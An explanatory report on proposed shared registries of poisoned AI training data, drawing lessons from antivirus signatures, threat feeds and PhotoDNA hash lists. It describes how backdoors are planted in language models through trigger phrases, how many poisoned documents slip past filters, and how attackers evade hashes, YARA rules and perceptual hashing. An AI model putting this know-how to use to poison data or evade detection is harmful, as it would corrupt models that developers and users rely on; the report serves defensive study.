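# Shared registries of known poisoned training data

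## What a shared registry of poisoned data would do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it learns behaviour its developer did not intend. A poison registry would be a list of known poisoned data, or of features that identify it. Several developers would contribute to the list and check their own data against it. Antivirus companies have kept similar lists of malicious software for decades, and online platforms keep them for images of child abuse. It is less clear that a registry would work for training text, mostly because text is easy to rewrite.

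### From a web page to a model

Suppose a prankster wants chatbots to talk about pancakes. The prankster picks a phrase that hardly anyone writes, "lilac teapot", opens a few free blogs and publishes 300 posts. Each starts by discussing a topic like gardening or trains, then switches to a pancake recipe right after the words "lilac teapot".

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, copies the blogs along with billions of other pages. The developer's software strips out menus and adverts, discards pages that look like spam, and passes the rest on to training. Training repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gets better at predicting the next words of the text. In these posts a pancake recipe always follows "lilac teapot", so the model learns that pattern along with grammar and geography. Months later a customer asks the finished chatbot how to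 get tea stains out of a lilac teapot, and it replies with a pancake recipe.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. The trigger here is two words. Testers who never type them see a normal chatbot, which is why backdoors are hard to find. If the planted behaviour involved computer code with a security hole instead of pancakes, it would be an attack rather than a prank.

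Some triggers are harder to write down. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes early attacks that inserted a fixed string such as "cf", and later ones that used the syntax of a sentence as the trigger. A registry could quote the string but only describe the syntax, and checking billions of pages against a description is much harder than searching them for a string. Some poison has no trigger and shifts a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. The review also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A list of bad documents is little use against model poisoning, since the victim may never see the documents.

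### One campaign, many developers

The prankster did not have to choose a target, because every developer whose crawler visited the blogs now holds the posts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the datasets, tools and ready-made models that developers share to a common well, and warns that poison in it can spread to every product that draws on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes one way poison could get in. The files of a large dataset sometimes sit on many separate servers, and developers keep downloading from servers that nobody checks. Whoever controls one of these servers can change what it delivers at any time.

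Some people are already trying to poison the whole AI industry's training data at once. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead any AI crawler that visits to collect code full of logic errors. The project aims to damage models generally, so the code has no trigger to look for. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that the project promised a "practically endless stream" of this material, and that nobody yet knew how many sites would join or how easily companies could filter it out.

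AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community on data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. It also describes how misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That episode does not show that any model learned the falsehood in training, because a search summary can draw on pages fetched a moment earlier.

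Poisoned data is easier to find when a company knows what to look for. To find the teapot backdoor from nothing, a company's engineers must notice a strange answer, guess which words caused it, and trace those words back through trillions of others to the blogs. If they share what they found, a second company only has to run a search. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, makes this argument for a sharing centre in which each developer would see the attacks that the others had observed.

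The more the second company's data overlaps with the first's, the more it gains. Developers crawl at different times and filter by different rules, and some of their text is privately licensed or generated by other models, so a list of bad web pages would not cover it. If a warning arrives before training, the developer can delete the posts. After that, the warning is still useful, but only because it identifies a phrase to test on the trained model.

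### Fingerprints, recall and false matches

Members of a registry would rarely want to send one another the poisoned data itself, but they could exchange fingerprints of it. The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. The hash changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Below are two sentences that differ in one letter, with their hashes from SHA-1, an older but still common hash function.

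| Sentence | SHA-1 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12` |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | `de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3` |

The same text gives the same cryptographic hash on any computer, so two companies can compare hashes and discover that they hold the same file without showing it to each other. This method finds only exact copies, because the hashes of two nearly identical sentences look unrelated.

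Comparing file hashes is useful against some kinds of AI poison. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reprints the SHA-1 hashes of four malicious model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. People download such files whole, so anyone can hash a download and compare the result with the published hashes.

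Hashes match web text less reliably, even when no attacker is trying to evade them. Two developers who crawled the same teapot post may hold different files because one kept the date at the top and the other removed it. Suppose the second company has all 300 posts, and the first company's hashes match 120 of them. Recall is the share of the harmful items present that a check finds, so recall here is 40%. Now suppose the second company searches for the phrase "lilac teapot" instead. It finds all 300 posts, so recall is 100%, but it also finds 45 pages by antique dealers and the author of a children's story. These are false matches, meaning harmless items wrongly flagged as listed. Losing those 45 pages would hardly matter, but if the prankster had chosen "good morning" as the trigger, removing every match would delete much of the collection.

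Small gaps in recall matter because an attacker needs only a little poisoned data to get through. *AI Integrity* argues that even an extremely accurate filter lets enough through. Its example is a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it starts from the finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. For that many to survive a filter with 99.9% recall, the attacker must plant a thousand times as many, which is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. At 99% recall, the attacker needs a tenth of that.

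The filter may still help, because the attacker now has to publish about 250,000 documents instead of 250, which gives people more chances to notice. But someone with a text generator can produce that many cheaply. The calculation also assumes that the filter misses items at random, whereas a registry would tend to miss documents that differ from its entries, and an attacker can deliberately make them different.

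The same calculation assumes no false matches, but every loose check produces some. If a check wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand, a developer with ten billion pages would lose ten million of them and would probably switch the check off.

### Known-bad and known-good lists

A poison registry lists known-bad items, so anything not on the list passes. The alternative is a list of known-good items, which lets through only what someone has vouched for. CSET leans towards this second approach, recommending that the US government have the most critical shared resources evaluated for security and made available from a trusted source. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends two tools for the same purpose: digital signatures (cryptographic seals that show who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since) and records of where data came from.

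Known-good lists work well against the hijacked server. If the people who compiled a dataset published a hash of every file at the start, a file that someone swapped later will no longer match its hash, even if nobody has seen the poison before. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was clean. If the teapot posts had been in the dataset when its compilers hashed it, the files containing them would still match.

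The larger problem is that nobody vouches for ordinary web content. A developer who refused every unsigned blog post and forum comment would lose most of what makes web data valuable. For that material, a list of known-bad data is more practical than requiring signatures, though it doesn't exclude new poison until somebody finds it.

### Five steps

Any registry of bad items, whatever it lists, needs people to do five things.

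1. Someone finds an item. In the example, an engineer at the first company reads through complaints, sees pancakes where there should be cleaning advice, and traces them to the blogs.
2. Someone confirms it. The posts might be a harmless joke with no effect on any model, or the accusation might come from a rival of the blogger. Without this step the list fills up with honest pages.
3. Someone turns it into a fingerprint. This could be a hash of each post, the trigger phrase, or the addresses of the blogs. The choice largely settles recall and false matches for everyone who uses the entry.
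4. Someone distributes the fingerprint to the members, and does so before their next training run. If the prankster can read the list as well, it doubles as a guide to which posts need replacing.
5. Members act on matches. They delete the posts, or try the phrase on models they have already trained. A member that receives the list and never runs it has gained nothing.

The steps depend on one another. Good fingerprints are useless if nobody finds poisoned data to fingerprint, and finding it quickly doesn't help if a company's lawyers delay its disclosure for a year. So it makes sense to judge the existing registries for malware, abuse images and software flaws on each step separately, and to ask whether poisoned text would make that step easier or harder.

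### Whether such a registry exists

Brief searches of the web, research papers and news found no public registry of poisoned training data shared between developers as of December 2026, though they could have missed one. Companies could also be sharing such information privately, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share some security information.

Existing public resources mostly stop before the third step. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, defines the technique of releasing a poisoned dataset for others to use, but lists no actual datasets. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the available sources of intelligence on attacks against AI and judged them a foundation, but incomplete. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The much larger AI Incident Database, with 1,366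 incidents by March 2026, records harms such as a fatal crash or a wrongful arrest, which doesn't help someone clean a training set. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest that a future knowledge base should store signatures of malicious datasets as well as malicious models, so that tools could scan for them, which would in effect make it a registry of poisoned data.

Two broader sharing schemes might one day include a registry of poisoned data. One is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that there is "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI operational failures in confidence. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, and could publish detection rules, a format that might suit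 a poisoning campaign. The proposal is still a draft open for comment, and the announcement does not mention poisoned training data. Its supporters have other failures in mind. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026), wants it for misbehaving AI agents because they often leave "no signature to match".

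The other scheme is the US government's plan for an AI information sharing and analysis center, modelled on the bodies through which banks and hospitals warn one another of cyberattacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials were still working on it, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the same official told reporters there was no timeline. *AI Integrity* objects that the planned center would serve the industries that use AI but leave out the companies that build it, and recommends that it explicitly cover data poisoning. A separate group that the White House announced in July does include AI developers, but Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its work as sharing cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which are different from poisoned documents.

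## Antivirus signatures and shared malware samples

Antivirus companies have listed known malicious software since the late 1980s. They have decades of experience with attackers who alter their files until the list no longer matches them, which would also be the main problem for a poison registry.

### From an infected computer to a signature

Suppose a receptionist at a dental clinic opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. The attachment is ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files so its author can demand payment for the key. The clinic's antivirus software has no record of the file and lets it run. A minute later, the antivirus software detects that the program is rewriting hundreds of documents, stops it, and sends a copy of it to the antivirus company.

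The company runs the copy in a sandbox, an isolated computer filled with decoy files. The program scrambles the decoys and displays a ransom note, leaving little doubt that it is malicious. An analyst then looks for something in the file that is unlikely to appear elsewhere, perhaps an oddly worded sentence in the ransom note, and turns it into a signature, a pattern of bytes, text or behaviour that security tools use to recognise known malicious material. The company checks the signature against a large collection of ordinary software and sends it to its customers. When a second clinic receives the same attachment that afternoon, its antivirus software blocks the file before anyone opens it.

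Checking new signatures against ordinary software matters because a faulty signature spreads as fast as a good one. In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a signature that matched a core Windows file, and thousands of office computers kept restarting.

Poisoned text would be much harder to confirm than malware. Malware does its damage when someone runs it, so analysts can often confirm a sample in minutes by running it in a sandbox. A poisoned web page does nothing until a developer trains a model on it, usually along with many similar pages, and even then the model may behave normally until someone types the trigger.

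### Signatures that are harder to escape

The fastest signature to check is a cryptographic hash of the whole file. A computer can look up a hash among millions almost instantly, and false matches are practically unknown. But changing one byte of the file is enough to evade detection, and software can make that change automatically for every victim.

A byte pattern matches a piece of the file, such as the sentence from the ransom note. The attacker can alter everything else and the signature still works. Many analysts write these patterns in YARA, a language for combining several pieces under a condition. YARA also works on ordinary text, so here is a rule for the prankster's pancake posts:

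```
rule lilac_teapot_posts
{
    strings:
        $trigger = "lilac teapot" nocase
        $a = "pancake" nocase
        $b = "batter" nocase
        $c = "maple syrup" nocase
    condition:
        $trigger and 2 of ($a, $b, $c)
}
```

The rule flags a file if it contains the trigger phrase and at least two of the three cooking terms. Few of the antique dealers' pages that matched on the phrase alone would also mention batter and maple syrup, so the rule would flag very few of them. A prankster who read the rule could evade it by writing about flapjacks and honey instead.

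An attacker who knows which bytes matter may need to change very little to avoid matching a byte pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested 13 antivirus engines, the scanning programs inside antivirus products. By altering about nine bytes in every million, they got the engines to pass 91% of malware samples as harmless, on average. Microsoft Defender passed the fewest, at 83%. The altered files were meant as training data and did not need to run, so some may have been broken, and an attacker who needs working malware has less freedom in what to change.

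A fuzzy hash measures how similar two files are. The tool ssdeep cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, computes a tiny hash of each piece, and joins the hashes into a fingerprint. If someone inserts a few lines, only the hashes near the insertion change, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. The user chooses how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and a looser setting finds more variants but flags more harmless files. Small changes scattered through the whole file defeat the method, because every piece then gets a new hash. Perceptual hashes do a similar job for images.

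Malware's behaviour is harder to disguise than its code. Ransomware has to encrypt files however its author rewrites it, so a tool that detects sudden mass encryption can stop a program that nobody has seen before. However, the program must be running to be detected this way, and a harmless backup tool may behave much the same. Some malware also stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. For poisoned text, the nearest equivalent would be to train a model on the suspect documents and see what it learned, which takes far more computation than running a program for a few minutes.

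Language models can now rewrite malicious scripts so that detectors miss them.

### Why competitors share samples

Most antivirus companies contribute to VirusTotal, even though they compete for customers. A Spanish security company launched the service in 2004, and Google bought it in 2012. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which scans it with more than 70 antivirus engines and shows the result from each. Subscribers to its data feeds can also get the files themselves.

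Sharing appeals to an antivirus company because it can get files that its own engine missed. If 30 rivals flag a program and its engine does not, the company can get a copy, study it, and release a signature the same day. It gives up fairly little in return, because rivals see its verdict on each file but not the signature that produced it. The companies can therefore keep competing on how well they detect malware.

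Some newer security companies used older companies' verdicts on VirusTotal without contributing a scanner of their own. In 2016 VirusTotal changed its terms to require companies that wanted to receive others' verdicts to add their own scanners to the public service.

AI developers could copy much of this design by exchanging suspect documents and verdicts while keeping their detection methods private. They would probably be more reluctant to share than antivirus companies are. A malware sample comes from an attacker and reveals little about the company that uploads it. A developer that reports a poisoned page also reveals that it collected the page, and perhaps that its filters let the page through. That information might be useful to a rival or a copyright lawyer.

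### How long a malware hash stays useful

The best-known figures on how often organisations encounter the same malware sample are about ten years old and come from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2015), a commentary by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes the 2015 report's finding that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation. Verizon compared files byte by byte, so a copy with one altered byte counted as a new sample.

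The following year, Verizon's *DBIR 2016 Report* (2016) compared 40 million malware records from several contributors. The records contained almost 3.8 million different hashes, and only about 20,000 of these, roughly 0.5%, turned up at more than one organisation. In one of the larger datasets, the time between the first and last sighting was 58 seconds or less for 99% of hashes.

The figure shows how rarely the contributors encountered the same file again. It doesn't show that malware files vanish within a minute, because most files appeared only once in the data, which gives them a lifespan of zero even if they then stayed on someone's disk for a year.

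Averages also hide the few files that spread widely. Palo Alto Networks supplied some of the 2016 data, and Unit 42's *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016) puts that contribution at more than 38 million network sessions carrying 2.7 million different samples, or about 14 sessions per sample. If most of those samples appeared only once, as Verizon found in its own analysis, a minority must have appeared very often. A list of hashes stops those repeat appearances, even though it's useless against most individual files.

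Newer figures are scarce. Stairwell (2025), a company that sells software for finding malware variants, examined 769 threat reports that security firms published between 2023 and mid-2025. The reports listed 10,262 file hashes. Stairwell's own software found another 16,104 files that it classified as variants of the same malware. If all of them really were variants, searching for the published hashes would have had a recall of at most 39%. Stairwell has an obvious interest in finding a large number of variants. Still, like Verizon's result, this one suggests that a published hash describes only one of several versions of a program.

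### What threat feeds miss

Companies also subscribe to threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of file hashes, attackers' internet addresses and similar clues. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malware hashes, collected mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. A few feeds overlapped heavily, but most did not, and most entries appeared in only one feed. If each feed covered most of the world's attacks, the feeds would largely agree with one another. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis for a period two years apart.

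A threat feed's coverage, or recall, is the share of all threats that it lists. Nobody can calculate it for most feeds, because nobody has a complete list of threats. A poison registry would have the same problem. Its operators could count entries and matches, but they wouldn't know how much poisoned data they had missed.

*A different cup of TI?* compares expensive feeds from two leading commercial vendors on 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries for a group appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of entry. The slower vendor listed shared entries about a month after the faster one, though this is a rough estimate based on only 44 entries. Even a delay of a few days would be too long for a file that attackers use once.

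Low overlap can mean that each list is poor, or that each contributor sees something the others don't, which would make pooling the lists worthwhile. *Helping hands* offers some support for the second reading. It examines a volunteer community that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to share website addresses used in scams and attacks. Existing detection systems already included 58.4% of the addresses on the group's blocklist when the group listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so most of the volunteers' COVID-19 addresses were new.

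Those addresses made up less than 4% of the list. The practice that kept false matches rare also skewed the list towards ordinary phishing, which other systems already handled. A poison registry could become skewed in the same way. Spam and crude junk are easy to confirm, and if members submitted mostly those, the registry would grow quickly but include little that developers' own filters had missed.

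One developer's entry for a poisoned web page should match another developer's data more often than a malware hash matches at a second company, at least if the comparison allows for differences in how each developer cleans up the page. Attackers can send a slightly different program to every victim, which is a large part of why so few malware hashes turn up twice. But a blog post usually looks the same to every visitor, and several developers may collect it.

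### False submissions

Attackers can submit files to any service that accepts them from the public. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI includes a 2020 case called VirusTotal Poisoning. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached the service within a short time. The samples all had the same creation time in their headers, and their code was 74 to 98% similar. The attacker, whom MITRE lists as unknown, had used a program to make mutated copies of one ransomware file. Some of the copies could not run but were still recorded as members of the family.

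Many malware detectors are machine learning models, and their developers often take training files and labels from VirusTotal. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker could use this to plant a backdoor. The researchers added a trigger to harmless programs and trained a detector on them. The detector learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, so it let through malware that carried the same trigger. The attack required poisoning about 7.5% of the training set on average, and the researchers estimated that an attacker would have to upload a few million files for it to work every time. They suggested hiding the trigger in a popular code library instead, so that other people's software would carry it into VirusTotal.

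Yang and colleagues needed far fewer files, because they also got the antivirus engines to mislabel them. They made malware look harmless, and they made the engines flag harmless programs by inserting short stretches of malware into them. For each of 60 target programs, they then added 100 mislabelled files to the training data of eight detectors. That was 0.06% of the data per target, or 3.7% for all 60. The detectors went on to misjudge 92% of the unaltered targets. They did almost as well as before on other files, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack. The strongest of six defences only reduced the attack's success rate to 82%.

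The researchers put the poisoned files into the training sets themselves, so the experiment does not show how often a real developer would pick them up. They did test the labelling step on VirusTotal, where it was much easier to get harmless files labelled as malware than to get malware labelled as harmless. Thirty harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26 antivirus engines flagging them, and dataset builders commonly count a file as malware at around ten. Thirty malware files went from 52 detections to 29, which would still count as malware.

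The number of antivirus engines that flag a file can overstate the evidence against it, because antivirus companies watch one another's verdicts. In 2010 Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, described an experiment in which it made 20 harmless files, deliberately flagged ten of them as malware, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files too. Their verdicts were probably copied from Kaspersky's, so agreement among 15 engines was little stronger as evidence than Kaspersky's verdict alone.

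False accusations could do lasting damage in a poison registry. Someone who wanted to erase a newspaper, critic or competitor from chatbots' knowledge could report their pages as poison, and a single accepted entry might lead every member to remove those pages from its training data. The people affected would have trouble finding out, because outsiders can't see which pages a training set leaves out. Limiting submissions to members would keep out most vandals, but it wouldn't stop false entries from spreading if members copied one another's verdicts without checking them. Each entry should therefore record who tested the document independently and how.

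### Why the industry kept signatures

Verizon declared in its 2015 report that "Signatures alone are dead", a line that Unit 42 called a mantra of the security industry. The 2016 report introduced its figures on hashes with the advice not to bother with them, but it also recommended up-to-date antivirus software for resisting espionage. Ten years later, Yang and colleagues still describe signatures and patterns as the foundation of antivirus scanning, because they are fast, well tested and rarely flag harmless files.

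Antivirus products now use signatures as a first pass rather than as their only defence. Signatures remain useful because old malware keeps circulating for years, and many criminals buy or copy tools that they don't know how to modify. Detecting these files by signature takes very little computation and leaves sandboxes and analysts free to examine unfamiliar ones.

Signatures also force attackers to keep changing their files. Verizon read its 58-second figure as a sign of how quickly they do so to avoid detection. If antivirus companies dropped their lists, attackers could go back to sending everyone the same file. Attackers can escape a hash with almost no effort by altering a byte, but finding a new way to encrypt files without being noticed is much harder, so the benefit of forcing changes depends on which kind of signature the defender uses.

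A registry that held only hashes of poisoned documents would keep those documents out of new models' training data and catch people who reuse someone else's poisoned dataset. It would do less to hinder an attacker with a text generator, who could replace the listed documents in an afternoon.

### Web pages last longer than malware files

Defenders have more time to identify a poisoned web page than a malware file. Malware has served its purpose once it has run on the victim's computer, and the attacker can use a different file the next day. A poisoned page has to stay online until a crawler collects it. After that, the attacker can edit or delete the page but not the crawler's copy.

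Such copies can last a long time. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives large parts of the web for anyone to use, still offers crawls from 2008. FineWeb, a public training dataset released in 2024, combines 96 of Common Crawl's crawls going back to 2013. If an engineer discovered the teapot posts three years after a crawler saved them, a registry entry would still match the archived copies, and developers planning to train on that archive could remove them. A month's delay in adding an entry would therefore often be tolerable, though the same delay makes a malware hash nearly useless.

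Some registry entries would stay valid longer than others. Li and colleagues observed that feeds of malware hashes only grow, because a malicious file never becomes harmless. Internet addresses change hands, so the researchers treated many address entries as valid for only 30 days. The hash of a poisoned blog post could stay in a registry forever, but the blog's address would need an expiry date. Otherwise, if the blog changed hands, the registry would also exclude the new owner's harmless posts.

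The advantage shrinks if the attacker generates pages on demand, as Poison Fountain might do with its faulty code. If each crawler receives different code, two developers may never hold the same document, and their hashes will overlap as little as malware hashes do. The web addresses that deliver the code would then be more useful registry entries than the code itself, as long as the project keeps using them.

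## PhotoDNA and the lists of child abuse images

People who collect child abuse images trade the same files for years, whereas few malware hashes turn up twice. A list of known files is therefore much more useful to an online platform than to an antivirus company. In 2025, companies sent 29.4 million images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that collects reports of such images in the United States, and fewer than half were unique. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

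The copies often differ slightly. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of two Facebook hashing tools, notes that people often add watermarks or text to these files or change their format. Each change gives the file a new cryptographic hash. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits an image. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009 and provides free to police and many platforms.

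### A perceptual hash of 64 bits

The simplest perceptual hashing programs shrink a photo to a grid of 8 by 8 squares, remove the colour, and work out the average brightness of the 64 squares. They then write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. The made-up results below are for a photo of a lighthouse, a copy of it saved at lower quality with a caption in the corner, and an unrelated photo of a birthday cake.

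```
lighthouse    captioned copy    birthday cake
11111111      11111111          00011000
11101111      11101111          00111100
11000111      11000111          01111110
11101111      11101111          01111110
11101111      11101111          00111100
00000110      00000010          11100111
00000100      00000100          11000011
00000000      00000111          10000001
```

To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions where they differ. The hashes of the lighthouse and its captioned copy differ in 4 of the 64 bits, while those of the lighthouse and the cake differ in 35. The platform chooses a threshold, the largest difference that still counts as a match. At a threshold of 10 bits, the captioned copy matches and the cake does not.

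If every bit of a 64-bit hash were a coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated images would differ in 32 bits on average. The chance that they differ in 10 bits or fewer would be about one in 100 million, because only about 184 billion of the 2⁶⁴ possible hashes (about 18.4 billion billion) are that close to any given hash.

That chance is small for one comparison, but a platform that checks a billion images against ten million entries makes 10¹⁶ comparisons and should expect about 100 million accidental matches. Because some images would match more than one entry, the platform would wrongly flag about 95 million images.

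A threshold of 4 bits would reduce accidental matches to about 370, but it would also miss more real copies. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) measured how many bits everyday edits change in perceptual hashes, including the widely used 64-bit pHash. Recompressing a photo usually left its pHash unchanged, but another common edit changed 10 or more bits in at least half of the photos, so a threshold of 4 would miss most copies edited that way.

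Longer hashes make chance matches rarer. A difference of 40 bits in a 256-bit hash, such as Facebook's PDQ, is the same proportion as 10 bits in a 64-bit hash, but two random 256-bit hashes would almost never be that close. Real images produce false matches more often than random hashes would.

### Why real images collide more often

Many photographs have sky at the top or a face in the middle, so some patterns of light and dark are much more common than others. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of different Flickr photos. The average distance between two pHashes was 31 bits, almost the same as for random hashes. But the closest pair differed in only 6 bits, and random hashes would produce a pair that close in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The two photos may have shown the same scene, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Another method,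 Wavehash, did far worse and gave 5,527 of the photos the same hash.

Shared decoration also makes the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photo, the average distance between pHashes fell from 31 bits to 27. When they added the same watermark instead, at least one pair of photos had identical hashes. Similarly, a loose text comparison could match two unrelated web pages because they share menus and cookie notices.

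Pictures of people seem especially prone to collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, studied NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple once planned to use to find abuse images on its customers' devices. If its bits were random, someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion, before expecting two to match exactly. Using only human faces, the researchers found several matches between different-looking images after 2¹⁶ hashes, or about 65,000. They also found near matches in PhotoDNA after between 25,000 and 131,000 hashes, depending on the threshold. Calculations that assume random bits are therefore a poor guide to false matches on a platform full of portraits.

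### PhotoDNA's 144 numbers

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full design. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) pieced together its likely steps from papers and a Microsoft presentation.

1. The software converts the image to shades of grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides these pixels into 36 overlapping squares, each 6 pixels wide.
3. In each square, it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom. That gives four numbers between 0 and 255 for each square, or 144 numbers for the whole image.

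The most common way to compare two images is to take the difference between each pair of numbers, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If all 144 numbers differ by 10, the distance is 120. Steinebach knew of no official threshold, so each user of PhotoDNA has to choose one.

To compare thresholds, Steinebach took 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses and made edited copies. Some copies were only recompressed, which PhotoDNA handles well, and others had edits that made them harder to match. The table shows, for four thresholds, how many copies PhotoDNA matched to their originals and how many photos it wrongly matched to a different photo.

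| Threshold | Recompressed copies matched | Copies with a harder edit matched | Photos wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 150 | 99% | 16% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 86% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 99% | 0.3% |

Steinebach suggested a threshold between 150 and 175 as a compromise, but warned that services checking billions of images might need a lower one. A false match rate of zero among 2,000 photos is weak evidence of the rate for a list of millions.

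NCMEC has claimed that PhotoDNA produces less than one false match in a trillion and misses under 2% of known images. Steinebach suspects that the first figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions, and he found the combination unrealistic for the harder edits. Even if the first figure is right and applies to each comparison, a platform checking a billion images against ten million entries could get up to 10,000 false matches.

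Many false matches should at least be easy to dismiss, because a reviewer can see that the photo is harmless. In a larger test, Steinebach compared 600 random photos with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo, and the next few pairs were shots from the same series, including one of giraffes moving their heads.

### Deliberate attacks on the hashes

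Steinebach tested ordinary edits, but Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) deliberately tried to fool the software in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They worked out a mathematical description that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They could then alter an image so that PhotoDNA no longer recognised it, although people would see no difference, or make a harmless image match an entry on a list. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

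An earlier paper, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, had instead found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust. The 2026 result is probably a better guide to what a skilled attacker can do, because nobody had published a mathematical description of PhotoDNA before. But Deryck and colleagues' conclusion that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal images is too strong for its everyday use. More than half of the images that NCMEC receives are still copies of others, so plenty of offenders evidently don't try to disguise them.

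A poison registry would face more determined opponents. Someone who plants a backdoor in a language model already knows a lot about how developers collect and filter text, and would probably test each document against any public matching method. An attacker could also force false matches by copying a newspaper article and changing only one paragraph to add the poison. If the registry listed that document and members compared texts loosely, they would also delete the newspaper's original.

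### Who builds and checks the lists

Three organisations are central to the lists. NCMEC receives reports from companies and the public through its CyberTipline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the British hotline for reporting abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs Project Arachnid, a crawler that looks for known images on the web and asks hosting companies to remove them. All three share hashes with companies, and some of the lists overlap. IWF announced in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* that companies could also get all of its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform.

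The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. At the end of that year, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. The IWF verifies each entry on its own list and grades it by severity. Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List* describes a tool that police can use to check a suspect's device against NCMEC's list.

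Outsiders can't easily check such a list, since possessing the images is a crime. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a technical report from the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists this as a limitation, because users have to trust a database they may be unable to inspect. To address the problem, NCMEC invited an outside company, Concentrix, to audit its list. Between October and December 2023, nine Concentrix moderators looked at all 538,922 unique images and videos then on the list, and two of them judged each item independently.

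Concentrix (2024) reported that 99.99% of the items met the federal definition of child pornography. The moderators raised 59 exceptions. They judged that 50 did not meet the definition and five were cartoons. Two were damaged videos, and in the other two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

About one questionable entry in 9,000 is an impressive result, but the audit had limits. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), the moderators used NCMEC's own review system and protocols, and Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000. The audit also tested only the files behind the hashes, so it could not measure how many abuse images are missing from the list, or how often PhotoDNA wrongly matches an innocent image, such as a holiday photo, to a correct entry.

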